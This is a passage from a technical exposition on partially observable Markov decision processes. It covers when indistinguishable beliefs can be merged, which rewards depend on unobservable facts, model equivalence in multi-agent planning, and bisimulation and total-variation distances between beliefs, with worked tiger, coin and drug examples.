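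In the tiger problem, the test vectors span the whole space, so any reward meets the criterion. With the single-use coins, a reward vector meets it only if the entry for the fair coin is the average of the entries for the two fixed coins. A reward of 1 for holding the fair coin has the vector (0, 1, 0, 0), which does not meet the criterion. An agent that is certain its coin is fixed, but thinks both directions equally likely, expects a reward of 0. An agent that is certain its coin is fair expects 1. If each could keep the coin and collect this reward once, or sell it for 0.6, the first should sell and the second should keep it. A planner that stored only the merged state would have to choose the same action for both.

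Merging can also make an agent perform badly when it would otherwise do well. In Spaan's two-state example, all beliefs are indistinguishable, so the merged space is a single point. The reward vector for action 1 is (r, −r), which is not a multiple of the all-ones vector. An agent that tracks its belief can alternate between the actions, but one that plans on the merged point cannot tell when to switch and can do no better than choose at random.

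The problem disappears if the agent sees its rewards and they take finitely many values. The reward is then part of the observation, and r_a is the sum, over the possible values x, of x times the vector of the test "take a, receive x". *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), which studies when recorded behaviour can separate two models, points out that adding the reward to the observation makes indistinguishability a finer relation. It also notes that a difference in reward helps separate two models only if the policy sometimes takes the actions that reveal it.

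### Predictive states that lose the task

The same criterion decides whether a predictive state can express a POMDP's rewards. Baisero and Amato prove that a linear function of the predictive state reproduces the rewards if every reward vector is a linear combination of the vectors of the chosen tests. This always holds when there are as many independent tests as hidden states, so it can fail only for smaller predictive states, which people value for their compactness. A non-linear function would not help. For example, in a POMDP with only one possible observation, the predictive state never changes, but the expected reward may.

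The condition is also necessary if the rewards have to be right at every belief, or if the beliefs that the agent can reach span the whole space. Baisero and Amato's proof of necessity assumes only that the agent can reach every state, which is too weak. Suppose that in the two-question world all four pairs of answers are equally likely at the start, and an unspent world gives a reward of 1 if its two answers agree. That reward fails the condition, but the agent's expected reward is always 1/2 before its question and 0 afterwards, which a predictive state can express.

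Their main example is a corridor of five cells. The agent picks up an item at the left end and drops it at the right end, earning 1 for each pickup and each drop, and it can carry only one item. It observes whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, but not whether it is carrying an item. There are ten hidden states but only five independent tests, because an agent with an item and an agent without one expect the same observations. The closest linear approximation to the rewards therefore gives 0.5 at either end, whether or not the agent is carrying an item. Under the true rewards, the agent should walk back and forth, earning 1 every four steps. An agent that follows the approximation walks to one end and stays there, because it expects 0.5 at every step, but it earns almost nothing.

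Baisero and Amato checked 63 POMDPs, 60 of them from a standard public collection, and found that 8 fail the condition. They could solve 6 of the 8 in reasonable time. For each, they ran four policies for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and scored them by the true rewards:

| Problem | Random actions | Optimal for the POMDP | Optimal for the approximated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven/hell | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
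| Line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Load/unload (the corridor) | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Paint | −4.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Parr | 4.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Stand-tiger | −122.3 | 49.2 | 0.0 |

In the corridor, planning with the approximated rewards is worse than acting at random. It leads to a loss in five of the six problems, and in the sixth every policy scores the same.

The fourth policy came from their remedy, the reward-predictive state, and matched the POMDP's optimal policy up to sampling noise. A reward-predictive state contains test probabilities and expected rewards after tests. To find one, we run the basis procedure starting with the all-ones vector and the reward vectors. The list still never has more vectors than there are hidden states. For the single-use coins with the fair-coin reward, it grows from three vectors to four, and no two beliefs merge.

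Baisero and Amato object to making the rewards visible instead, because an agent that sees its rewards can infer the hidden state from them, which changes the problem. They also note that rewards are often available during training but not when the agent is in use. Their remedy suits that situation, but not an agent that never receives reward data, because it would have no way to estimate the extra entries.

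### A best action that no one can learn

Kosoy starts with rewards that the agent does not perceive. For example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result, but somebody could check it. Kosoy then uses a small example to show that a reward nobody could ever check is different.

An environment has three states, with rewards of 1/2, 0 and 1, and the agent starts in the first. It has two actions and always receives the same observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the state with reward 1 and the second to the state with reward 0. Under the other, the actions are swapped. The agent knows the reward of each state, and it can undo any mistake at the next step. But the best policy differs between the hypotheses, and no sequence of actions gives evidence about which is true.

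The agent can still plan. If it thinks both hypotheses equally likely, it expects a reward of 1/2 at each step whatever it does. With γ = 0.9 its expected total discounted reward is 5, whereas an agent that knew the true hypothesis would earn 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. The difference of 4.5 is the agent's Bayesian regret, its average shortfall relative to an agent that knows the true rules from the start.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, which the agent can compute, does not remove the difficulty. Every policy keeps the same expected total, because averaging first over what the agent does not know and then over its histories gives the overall average, but the regret changes. In the example, the replacement reward is always 1/2, so the reference agent also earns 5 and the regret falls from 4.5 to 0. The reference agent knows how the world moves, but its rewards still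 reflect the ignorance of the agent it is supposed to outperform. Zero regret would normally mean that the agent has nothing left to learn, but here the regret is zero because it leaves out what the agent does not know.

The regret depends on how much the hidden facts matter to the choice. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) gives an exact formula for a choice between two actions. Let d be the difference between their costs, which varies with the hidden state. The loss that no policy based on observations can avoid is half the difference between the average of |d| and the absolute value of the average of d. In Kosoy's example, d is 1 or −1, so the unavoidable loss per step is 0.5 at even odds and 0.15 if the agent gives one hypothesis probability 0.85. The loss is zero whenever one action is at least as good as the other in every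 state the agent considers possible.

The same difficulty arises in "monitored" MDPs, where the agent sees the state but a separate process, the monitor, determines which rewards it sees. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if one policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart, and hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of them. For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, propose assuming the lowest possible value for any reward that can never be seen. In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. The agent never sees what the third path brought, so it takes the gold. In Kosoy's example, the same caution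 means choosing at random, which guarantees an expected 1/2 per step under either hypothesis.

### Rewards defined on instrumental states

Kosoy instead proposes restricting which rewards an agent may have, by defining them on instrumental states, which differ only if some experiment could distinguish them. In the example, the states with rewards 0 and 1 behave identically, so the reward depends on a label in the model. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything in the world.

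An instrumental reward function is an affine, continuous function of the instrumental state. Affine means that the reward of a mixture of instrumental states is the same mixture of their rewards. This is required because no experiment can distinguish such a mixture from a lottery between the states, and by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a rational agent values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. Continuity means that instrumental states that agree closely on all tests up to some large length have nearly equal rewards. This excludes, for example, a reward equal to the probability that a light flashes infinitely often, which no finite run could estimate.

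For a finite POMDP, exactly these rewards meet the criterion above. An affine function of the merged state is a linear combination of test probabilities, and each test probability is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state.

Kosoy's Theorem 1 connects these rewards to experiments. An experiment here is a policy that stops with probability 1 in every environment, together with a bounded score for each history at which it can stop. The expected score of any experiment is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state in which it starts. Conversely, every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 is the expected score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2.

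In the two-question world, the agent can ask only one question. Let p and q be the chances that the first and second answers are 1, and let the reward be (1 + p − q)/2. The agent tosses a fair coin to decide which question to ask. If it asks the first, its score is the answer. If it asks the second, its score is 1 minus the answer. The expected score is p/2 + (1 − q)/2, which equals the reward, although the agent cannot learn both p and q from a single run.

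Kosoy proves the converse by approximating the reward with functions that depend only on the next n steps. The reward is the first approximation plus a series of ever smaller corrections. The experimenter draws one term at random, with larger terms more likely, and runs the finite experiment for that term. The score is then rescaled to account for the probability of drawing that term.

The score estimates the reward of the state before the experiment, and the experiment may destroy that state. Kosoy imagines a paperclip-making AI with a closed box. Levers on the box control machinery that can bend the scrap metal inside. Opening a shutter shows the metal's shape but makes the machinery thrash about and ruin the metal. The AI can learn which lever movements make paperclips by opening the shutter occasionally, but to have paperclips it must keep the shutter closed most of the time and leave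 them unseen.

Kosoy then proves that such rewards are learnable in a simple setting where the agent sees which state it is in but not the state's reward. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier, and it can find out by experiment. If the experiments used to estimate rewards have bounded expected length and no mistake is irreversible, the average regret per step goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. In the earlier example with one observation, the average regret per step approaches 1/2.

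### The agent's own death

The condition about irreversible mistakes already excludes death, but Kosoy acknowledges that death is also a problem for the definition of the reward. For example, a bodyguard robot might have the goal of keeping a person alive. If assassins fire at the person and the robot can save them only by blocking the bullets with its body, it seems reasonable for the robot to do so.

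Suppose that a destroyed robot receives one special observation forever. Then there is only one instrumental state after its destruction, with the same reward whether or not the person survived. If that reward is high enough, the robot will block the bullets, but it will be just as willing to destroy itself when doing so saves no one. If the reward is low, it will never sacrifice itself. No fixed reward makes the robot sacrifice itself only when that would save the person. Kazemipour and colleagues recommend assuming the worst about unseen rewards, which would make this reward low.

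Kosoy considers three ways out:

- The robot might expect to continue as a "ghost" that goes on receiving observations of the room but can no longer affect it. The person's survival would then be observable in the required sense. Kosoy calls this a fragile construct, since it depends on the robot's prior favouring such a continuation.
- The robot might have many dead states that all give the same observation but have different rewards. This allows sensible self-sacrifice at once, at the price of the learning guarantee.
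- The robot might defer to an adviser who knows which irreversible actions are worth taking. Rewards in dead states could then be arbitrary, while rewards in living states would still have to be instrumental. Kosoy expects a learning guarantee to be provable here but leaves the proof to future work.

The second option is a large concession, because it allows back in the kind of reward that the definition was meant to exclude. The third moves the difficulty to the adviser, who needs a source for the values of the dead states.

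### Caring about what leaves no trace

The case for caring about unobservable facts also applies beyond robots. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the rule that whatever one cannot see does not exist. Suppose someone sends a photon towards the void between distant galaxies. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be unable to affect the sender ever again. The physical laws that fit everything the sender has observed imply that it still exists. A theory in which it vanishes needs an extra exception that no evidence supports, so a Bayesian who favours simple theories gives it less probability. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky adds a spaceship that passes out of reach in the same way. The claim that the ship continues to exist is true, although nobody left behind can test it.

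If the ship carries people, the decision to launch depends on whether the sender believes their colony would survive, even though the sender will never find out. A sender who valued only checkable outcomes would see no difference between a colony that flourishes beyond the horizon and one that dies there, and most people would think that a defect in the sender's values. The theory of POMDPs allows the sender to care about the difference, because the belief MDP has an optimal policy for any reward on hidden states, including rewards that no test vector reflects.

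Kosoy's side also has a strong case. A reward on hidden states is defined in terms of one model's states, and other models may make all the same predictions without containing those states. For example, the single-use coins have a smaller equivalent POMDP with no fair coin in it. An agent that wants a fair coin would lose its goal by changing to the smaller model, and no evidence could show whether the change was a mistake. An instrumental reward, by contrast, has a value in every model. Also, if the agent's prior about an untestable fact is wrong, no observation can correct it.

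The argument from learning shows that an agent cannot discover how to pursue some goals. It does not show that having those goals is irrational, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. The spaceship also differs from the monster because, if the sender could board a second ship and keep watching, the law that ships survive the crossing would be testable, even though the fate of the first ship is not. Kosoy discusses a wider class of rewards, called semi-instrumental, that can depend on the agent's remembered history as well as on the current instrumental state. Such a reward could give value to the colony by combining the memory of having launched a sound ship with the testable law. However, semi-instrumental rewards are too flexible to explain behaviour, since for any policy and any prior, some semi-instrumental reward makes the policy optimal. Also, if nobody could ever board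 a ship, only the prior would favour the law.

### What would have happened otherwise

Some goals depend on what another action would have led to, rather than on hidden labels or future observations. Armstrong's counterfactual equivalence formalizes this. The agents in a group share an "environment policy", a list that fixes the initial state and the outcome of every chance event, for every state, action and time. A model assigns a probability to each list. For any such group, two counterfactually equivalent models assign the same probability to the agents seeing any given set of histories.

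Suppose that the two questions are two drugs, the answer 1 means that the patient recovers, and each patient can take only one drug. Consider three beliefs about the four hidden states:

| | Outcomes independent | Outcomes always agree | Outcomes always differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate on the first drug | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Recovery rate on the second drug | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of patients for whom the choice of drug matters | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

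A randomised trial can measure the first two rows but not the third, however many patients it enrols. If the recovery rates were 0.7 and 0.6, the share in the third row could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7.

A doctor who counts recoveries has a reward that meets the criterion. A doctor who also counts a harm of 1 whenever a patient fails to recover but would have recovered on the other drug does not. The expected harm is 0 if the outcomes always agree and 1/2 if they always differ. This reward is not tied to a single model in the way that the fair-coin reward is, however. Armstrong considers quantities that are averages of some number attached to the initial state of a deterministic model, and proves that any such quantity has the same form in every other deterministic model that is counterfactually equivalent to the first. So there are three grades of reward, according to how large a change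 of model they survive:

| Reward for | Defined in every indistinguishable model | Defined in every counterfactually equivalent model |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery on the drug taken | Yes | Yes |
| Both drugs having the same outcome | No | Yes |
| The unused coin being fair | No | No |

The last row follows from the fact that a fair single-use coin is counterfactually equivalent to an even mixture of fixed ones.

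The doctor cannot observe the harm, but this may not affect the choice between the two drugs. With recovery rates of 0.7 and 0.6, the expected harm is between 0 and 0.3 for the first drug and between 0.1 and 0.4 for the second. The trial cannot narrow either range, but the second drug's expected harm is always exactly 0.1 higher, because the drugs' expected harms differ by as much as their recovery rates.

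## Beliefs that lead an agent to the same choices

Two doctors can disagree about how often the two drugs would have the same outcome and still prescribe the same drug. Their beliefs are then equivalent in a second sense, which concerns what an agent does instead of what it expects to observe. Both senses are called "behavioural equivalence", as Zeng and Doshi (2014) point out in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*. Some authors use the term for bisimulation, which one can check from a model's definition alone. Zeng and Doshi use it to compare solutions, which requires finding the best policies first.

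### Each plan is a linear function of the belief

When finitely many steps remain, a plan is a policy drawn as a tree that branches on observations. Let α_p be the column vector whose entry for state s is the expected total reward from s under plan p. If p starts with action a and continues with plan p_o after observation o, then

α_p = r_a + γ Σ_o M_ao α_{p_o}.

The same multiplications by joint kernels produce the test vectors, but there the starting point is the all-ones vector and here it is the rewards. An agent with belief b that follows p expects b α_p, which is linear in b. The best it can do is

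V_n(b) = max over p of b α_p.

There are finitely many plans, so the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief. Smallwood and Sondik published this result in 1973, and the argument from plans follows Kaelbling and colleagues. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the average value of the beliefs the agent might move to is at least the value of its current belief. Free information can therefore never lower the agent's expected reward.

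The plans also divide up the space of beliefs. Each plan is best on a flat-sided region, which may be empty. If a plan is best at two beliefs, it is also best at every mixture of them. An agent that knows which region its belief is in can pick the best plan there and follow its branches to the end without updating its belief again.

In the worst case, the number of regions grows very fast with the horizon. White notes that N linear functions for one horizon can give up to |A| × N^|O| for the next. Most of these functions are not the highest at any belief. In the tiger problem, only five of the 27 two-step plans are needed, and five are also enough for four steps.

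With no final step, the optimal value is still convex, but it may have infinitely many pieces. Hansen's *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* shows that if the number of pieces is finite, some controller with finitely many memory states is optimal. The discounted tiger problem is one such case. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the structure of its regions stayed the same from 56 steps to 105, the most their numerical precision allowed.

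### One step left, then two

In the tiger problem, let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. With one decision left, listening is worth −1, opening the right door is worth 110b − 100, and opening the left door is worth 10 − 110b. Listening is therefore best when b is between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent with b = 0.5 and an agent with b = 0.85 should both listen, although the first gives the report "left" a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.745. If we know only that listening is best for an agent, its probability for the report "left" could be anything from 0.22 to 0.78.

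With two steps left, Kaelbling and colleagues find five regions:

| Belief that the tiger is on the left | First action | After "left" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | Listen | Open left | Open left |
| 0.02 to 0.39 | Listen | Listen | Open left |
| 0.39 to 0.61 | Listen | Listen | Listen |
| 0.61 to 0.98 | Listen | Open right | Listen |
| 0.98 to 1 | Listen | Open right | Open right |

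(In the two outer regions the agent would do equally well to open the door first and listen afterwards, since both orders give the same total.)

The agents at 0.5 and 0.85 still take the same first action, but they no longer have the same plan. If both hear "left", the agent at 0.5 listens again and the agent at 0.85 opens the right-hand door. So "the same choices" can mean the same action now or, much more strictly, the same plan for all the remaining steps.

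Whether two beliefs lead an agent to the same choices depends on the rewards. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 40 instead of 100, then on the last step the agent at 0.85 would open the right-hand door, while the agent at 0.5 would still listen. Indistinguishable beliefs, by contrast, remain indistinguishable whatever the rewards are, as long as the agent does not observe the rewards.

### Predictions, actions and values

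Here are five pairs of beliefs, each for an agent with one decision left. In the coin example, the agent can sell its unused coin for 0.6, or keep it and earn 1 if the coin is fair.

| Pair of beliefs | Same predictions | Same best action | Same optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: 0.5 and 0.85 | No | Yes | Yes (−1) |
| Tiger: 0.92 and 0.97 | No | Yes | No (1.2 and 6.7) |
| Tiger: 0.03 and 0.97 | No | No | Yes (6.7) |
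| Single-use coin: mixture of fixed coins, and fair | Yes | No | No (0.6 and 1) |
| Spaan's example: certain of state 1, and of state 2 | Yes | No | Yes (r) |

The agents in the first row act alike but make different predictions, while those in the fourth row make the same predictions but act differently. The agents at 0.03 and 0.97 have the same value, but they open opposite doors and expect opposite reports. In Spaan's example, agents with the same predictions and the same value still choose different actions.

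Under the condition on rewards from the last section, indistinguishable beliefs have the same best plans, so two agents holding them can differ only in how they break ties. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) proves a related result for teams. If two of an agent's histories give the same joint probabilities for the hidden state and its teammates' histories, the agent has the same best response after both, whatever its teammates' policies. A planner can therefore merge the two histories without loss. This result needs no extra condition on rewards because the probabilities cover the hidden state itself.

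No such condition makes equal value enough to establish bisimilarity. Mahadevan (2026), in *Universal Decision Learners*, notes that two states in a fully observable MDP can have the same optimal value without being bisimilar. Mahadevan suggests that recording the value under every relevant policy would be enough to recover bisimulation, but states can have equal expected values under every policy and still not be bisimilar. In the example from Castro and colleagues, chance settles the later rewards one step sooner from one state than from the other, but the expected reward at each step is the same. Only one action is available, so there is only one policy, and both states have the same value under it even though they are not bisimilar.

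### Merging the beliefs of another agent

The second relation is most useful to an agent that must predict what other agents will do. In an interactive POMDP, a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, the hidden state includes models of the other agents. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes this state for an agent i that shares its world with one other agent j. It consists of the physical state and a model of j, which contains j's belief and j's "frame", covering its actions, observations and rewards. Because j's belief can take a continuum of values, even a problem with two doors has infinitely many hidden states.

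Zeng and Doshi credit Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) with the idea of grouping all the models of j that have the same solution. This makes the space finite, so i can solve its problem exactly. With one step left in the tiger problem, i needs three probabilities to describe j's belief, one for each region, and with two steps left it needs five.

Merging models of j that have the same solution loses nothing if j's model affects i only through what j does. *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (2020) lists two of the framework's assumptions, that i cannot observe j's model directly and that i's actions do not change it directly. In addition, i must not care about j's beliefs for their own sake. The framework allows such preferences, but most applications leave them out. A solution fixes what j does after every sequence of observations, and the probabilities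 of those observations depend only on the physical state and the agents' actions. Everything that can happen to i therefore has the same probability under two models with the same solution. Zeng and Doshi prove that i's best policy does not change if i keeps one model from each class of models with the same solution and gives it the total probability of the class.

Beliefs that lead j to the same plan are indistinguishable to i, in the same sense as before. But i may also be unable to distinguish beliefs that lead j to different plans, if j's actions have no effects that i can observe.

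Zeng and Doshi also assume that j's frame is known, so that the models of j differ only in their beliefs, and that j acts optimally, picking at random among equally good actions. They tested the method on a two-agent tiger problem, in which each agent hears growls and the creak of any door the other opens, and on a two-agent version of Smallwood and Sondik's machine-maintenance problem. At level 1, i models a j that does not model i, and at level 2, i models a j that does.

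| Problem | Steps | Time with every model kept | Time with equivalent models merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, level 1 | 4 | 5.8 s | 0.47 s |
| Tiger, level 1 | 8 | Out of memory | 10.5 s |
| Tiger, level 2 | 3 | 3 min 24 s | 11 s |
| Maintenance, level 2 | 4 | 5 min 12 s | 1.1 s |

Both methods give exact solutions. The merged version still slows down quickly, taking just over two hours for 14 steps of the level 1 tiger problem. In a third test, where a drone searched a small grid for a fugitive, merging gave a much smaller reduction, from 30 models of the fugitive to 16 classes.

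Some of the computation goes into solving the models to learn which ones are equivalent. Zeng and Doshi therefore also tried solving only some of the models and reusing each solution for nearby beliefs, but this gives the wrong plan when a region's boundary separates the two beliefs. *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models*, by Zeng, Doshi and colleagues, compares only parts of the plans.

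A coarser grouping puts together all models of agent j that take the same action at the current step. The tiger problem then never needs more than three classes, but a model's class no longer determines its later actions. With two steps left, the listening class contains the beliefs 0.5 and 0.85, and only one of them leads to opening a door after the observation "left". Agent i therefore has to assign a probability to each possible next action. The correct probability usually depends on the physical state, and when it does, Zeng and Doshi use an average. As a result, in one example i may expect j to open the right-hand door, then listen, then open a door again, although none of the original models would do this.

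### The bully and the teacher

In *Minimal Mental Models*, Pynadath and Marsella (2007) merge models that differ in preferences instead of beliefs. In their simulated classroom, a bully decides whether to pick on a victim while another student looks on and a teacher may punish. The bully does not know how much weight the teacher gives to each of the three students. Dividing the possible weights into steps of 0.1 gives 66 candidate teachers. A teacher can respond in seven ways to each of four situations, so there are 7⁴ = 2,401 possible punishment policies.

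Pynadath and Marsella ran this for 66 types of bully, each with different preferences, and assumed that the teacher knows which type she faces. After they merged the teacher models that had the same policy, 58 types of bully had five models left and the other eight had four. Across all 4,356 pairings of a bully with a teacher, the teacher chose only eight different policies. Most of the other policies, such as punishing the bully only when he behaves, would make no sense for her.

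They then dropped any model that the bully could mistake for another without losing any expected utility, which left two to four models. For example, a bully who cares only about hurting the victim doesn't need to distinguish teachers who would punish him from teachers who would not. If the bully accepts a loss of up to 10% of his expected utility, seven types of bully need only one model, which is the same as not modelling the teacher at all. Another type needs four models even if it accepts a loss of 25%.

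The second step is safe only if the bully is certain which teacher he has, although Pynadath and Marsella regard it as safe. Suppose picking on the victim is worth 10 under one teacher, 1 under a second and −5 under a third, and leaving the victim alone is always worth 0. Mistaking the first teacher for the second does no harm when the bully is certain, because his best action is the same under both. But if he thinks he is equally likely to have the first or the third teacher, he should pick on the victim, for an expected payoff of 2.5. If he thinks he is equally likely to have the second or the third, he should leave the victim alone, because picking on him has an expected payoff of −2. Merging teachers with identical policies avoids this problem, because replacing one with the other never changes the bully's expected payoff, whatever his beliefs.

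Even that first step assumes that only behaviour matters to the modeller. Pynadath and Marsella themselves give the counterexample of a teacher who would rather be liked than feared, even though her students obey her completely either way.

### What an onlooker can infer

Someone who knows the rewards and sees an agent listen on the last step of the tiger problem learns only that the agent's belief that the tiger is behind the left-hand door is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent opens the right-hand door, that belief is at least 0.9.

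An onlooker can learn more about an agent's initial belief by watching for longer, especially if it hears the same reports as the agent. With two steps left, an agent that listens, hears "left" and opens the right-hand door must have started with a belief of 0.61 or above. If it listens again, it started between 0.02 and 0.61. In the discounted problem with no final step, an agent opens the right-hand door once its belief passes a fixed threshold. If it listened at least once first, the onlooker can use the number of reports it needed to work out its initial odds to within a factor of 5.7, which is how much a single report changes the odds. Watching further doesn't narrow that range, because opening the door resets the agent's belief.

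Inferring an agent's belief from its actions requires knowing its rewards. An agent that opens the right-hand door on the last step must assign a probability of at least 0.9 to the tiger being behind the left door if the penalty for finding the tiger is 100, but only 0.78 if the penalty is 40. The action alone therefore can't distinguish a confident agent from a less confident one with a smaller penalty.

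Actions can also reveal differences in belief that no observation of the world could. If an agent sells its unused coin for 0.6, it gives the coin a probability of at most 0.6 of being fair, although no toss could show whether the agent is right. An onlooker who sets the price can narrow this down further, since an agent that sells at 0.6 but refuses 0.5 puts the probability between the two.

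## Beliefs that are hard, but not impossible, to tell apart

Changing one probability in a model by 0.001 can make two indistinguishable beliefs distinguishable. In the example of the two rooms with the beeping door, all beliefs about the person's position are indistinguishable when the person leaves each room with probability 0.3. If the probability for one room is 0.301 instead, the vector for hearing a beep becomes (0.3, 0.301). This is not a multiple of the all-ones vector, so by the exact test any two different beliefs can be told apart. In practice, a listener would typically need more than a million steps to be fairly sure which room the person started in.

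Bisimulation is just as fragile, because it requires probabilities to agree exactly. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the probabilities in a model usually come from experiments or rough estimates, which makes such a definition hard to use.

### Two nearly identical coins

Suppose an agent repeatedly tosses a coin whose fixed probability of giving a 1 is either 0.49 or 0.51. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.51 coin by 0.51/0.49, about 1.04, and each 0 divides them by the same number. Each toss therefore moves the natural logarithm of the odds up or down by 0.04. If the coin is the 0.51 coin, the average change is 0.51 × 0.04 − 0.49 × 0.04 = 0.0008. This is the evidence per toss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

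An agent that starts at even odds and wants 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, needs log-odds of ln 19 = 2.94. The expected log-odds reach that level after about 3,700 tosses, but in about one in nine runs of that length, the tosses still favour the wrong coin. An agent can instead stop as soon as the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction, which happens when one result has come up 74 more times than the other. This takes about 3,300 tosses on average.

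### Distances between beliefs

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let D_H(b, b') be the largest total variation distance, over all policies, between the distributions of H-step histories that the policy produces from b and from b'. If b and b' are equally likely to be the true starting distribution, an experimenter who picks the best policy and sees one history can guess correctly with probability (1 + D_H)/2.

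For certainty of the 0.49 coin and certainty of the 0.51 coin, the distances are as follows:

| Tosses | D_H | Chance of guessing the coin correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 3,700 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With two hidden states, D_H is proportional to the difference between the beliefs. If one agent gives the 0.51 coin a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, the distance between their beliefs is a fifth of the number in the table.

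D_H is never larger than the total variation distance between the beliefs, because the history depends on the belief only through the hidden state. It never falls as H grows, because a longer history contains the shorter one. Two beliefs about n hidden states that agree exactly on all tests of length n − 1 agree on all tests, but beliefs that nearly agree on those tests can still differ greatly on longer ones. In the coin example, n = 2, and the coins differ by 0.02 on tests of length 1 but by 0.95 after 10,000 tosses.

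An agent that cares less about the distant future may want a single number that gives less weight to long experiments. Kosoy defines the distance between two n-step instrumental states as the largest difference that any affine function with values between 0 and 1 can make between them. For a fixed number of steps, such functions are exactly the expected scores of experiments scored between 0 and 1, so this distance equals D_n. For an unlimited future, Kosoy multiplies each D_n by λⁿ, for some λ between 0 and 1, and takes the largest result:

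d_λ(b, b') = the largest value of λⁿ D_n(b, b') over all n.

The distance between the two coins is 0.02 for λ = 0.9, 0.07 for λ = 0.99 and 0.54 for λ = 0.9999. Kosoy uses d_λ to identify rewards that an agent can estimate in a reasonable time. If small changes in d_λ cause only proportionally small changes in an instrumental reward, an agent can measure that reward with an experiment of bounded expected length.

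### Bisimulation metrics

Ferns and colleagues measure distance one step at a time. Their metric applies to the states of a fully visible MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, and it satisfies

d(s, s') = max over a of [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(s', a)| + c_T K_d(s, s', a) ].

The positive constants c_R and c_T add up to at most 1. K_d is the Kantorovich distance between the two distributions of the next state. It is the smallest total, over all ways of rearranging one distribution into the other, of the probability moved from each state u to each state v multiplied by d(u, v). Because K_d depends on d, the definition is recursive, and the metric is its smallest solution. One can compute it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. After n rounds the error is at most c_Tⁿ.

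The distance between two states is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar, and small when they are almost bisimilar. If the discount factor γ is at most c_T, the optimal values of two states differ by at most d(s, s')/c_R. Merging states that lie within ε of a chosen state changes their values by at most 2ε/(c_R(1 − γ)). With c_R = 1 − γ and γ = 0.9, this bound is 200ε. No value can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05.

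On a grid of 25 cells, Ferns and colleagues compared their metric with a faster version that uses total variation between classes of bisimilar states. The faster version took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the time to compute, but when the discount factor was high, it jumped from merging no cells to merging all of them.

Beliefs are also the states of a fully visible process, so the same recursion applies to them. To compare predictions instead of rewards, we use the observation-labelled belief MDP and assign a distance of 1 whenever the two observations differ. The resulting bisimulation distance is zero exactly when the beliefs are indistinguishable, but it can greatly exaggerate small differences. It is the smallest probability that two runs, one from each belief, ever disagree, taken over all ways of pairing them step by step. For the two coins, the best pairing makes the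 results agree with probability 0.98 at each toss, so the runs disagree at least once in 100 tosses with probability 0.87. An experimenter sees only one of the runs, which makes the beliefs much harder to tell apart, and D_100 is only 0.16.

### What merging nearby beliefs costs

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each depends only on the action and the observation that follows it. The total reward over H steps is then a function of the history, with values between 0 and H. The averages of such a function under two distributions differ by at most H times the total variation distance. So for any policy π,

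|V^π(b) − V^π(b')| ≤ H D_H(b, b'),

where V^π(b) is the expected total from b under π. Now let an agent at b follow the policy π' that is best for b', and let π* be the policy that is best for b. Write D for D_H(b, b'). Then

V^π'(b) ≥ V^π'(b') − H D ≥ V^π*(b') − H D ≥ V^π*(b) − 2H D.

The first and third steps use the bound above, and the second holds because π' is best for b'. Treating b as b' therefore lowers the value by at most 2H D_H(b, b').

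Suppose the agent bets on each toss of its coin and receives 1 for a correct bet. Over 100 tosses, an agent that knows it has the 0.51 coin expects to receive 51. If it instead follows the plan for the 0.49 coin, it expects 49, a loss of 2. The bound allows a loss of 32 because it also has to cover rewards that depend on history in whatever way best separates the two beliefs.

For discounted rewards, the reward at step h can differ by at most D_h, which is at most d_λ(b, b')/λ^h. The discounted differences therefore add up to a loss of at most 2d_λ(b, b')/(λ − γ) for any λ larger than the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.99, this bound is 1.5 for the coins, while the actual loss is 0.2.

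None of this covers rewards for hidden facts, for which two beliefs at distance zero can still call for different choices.

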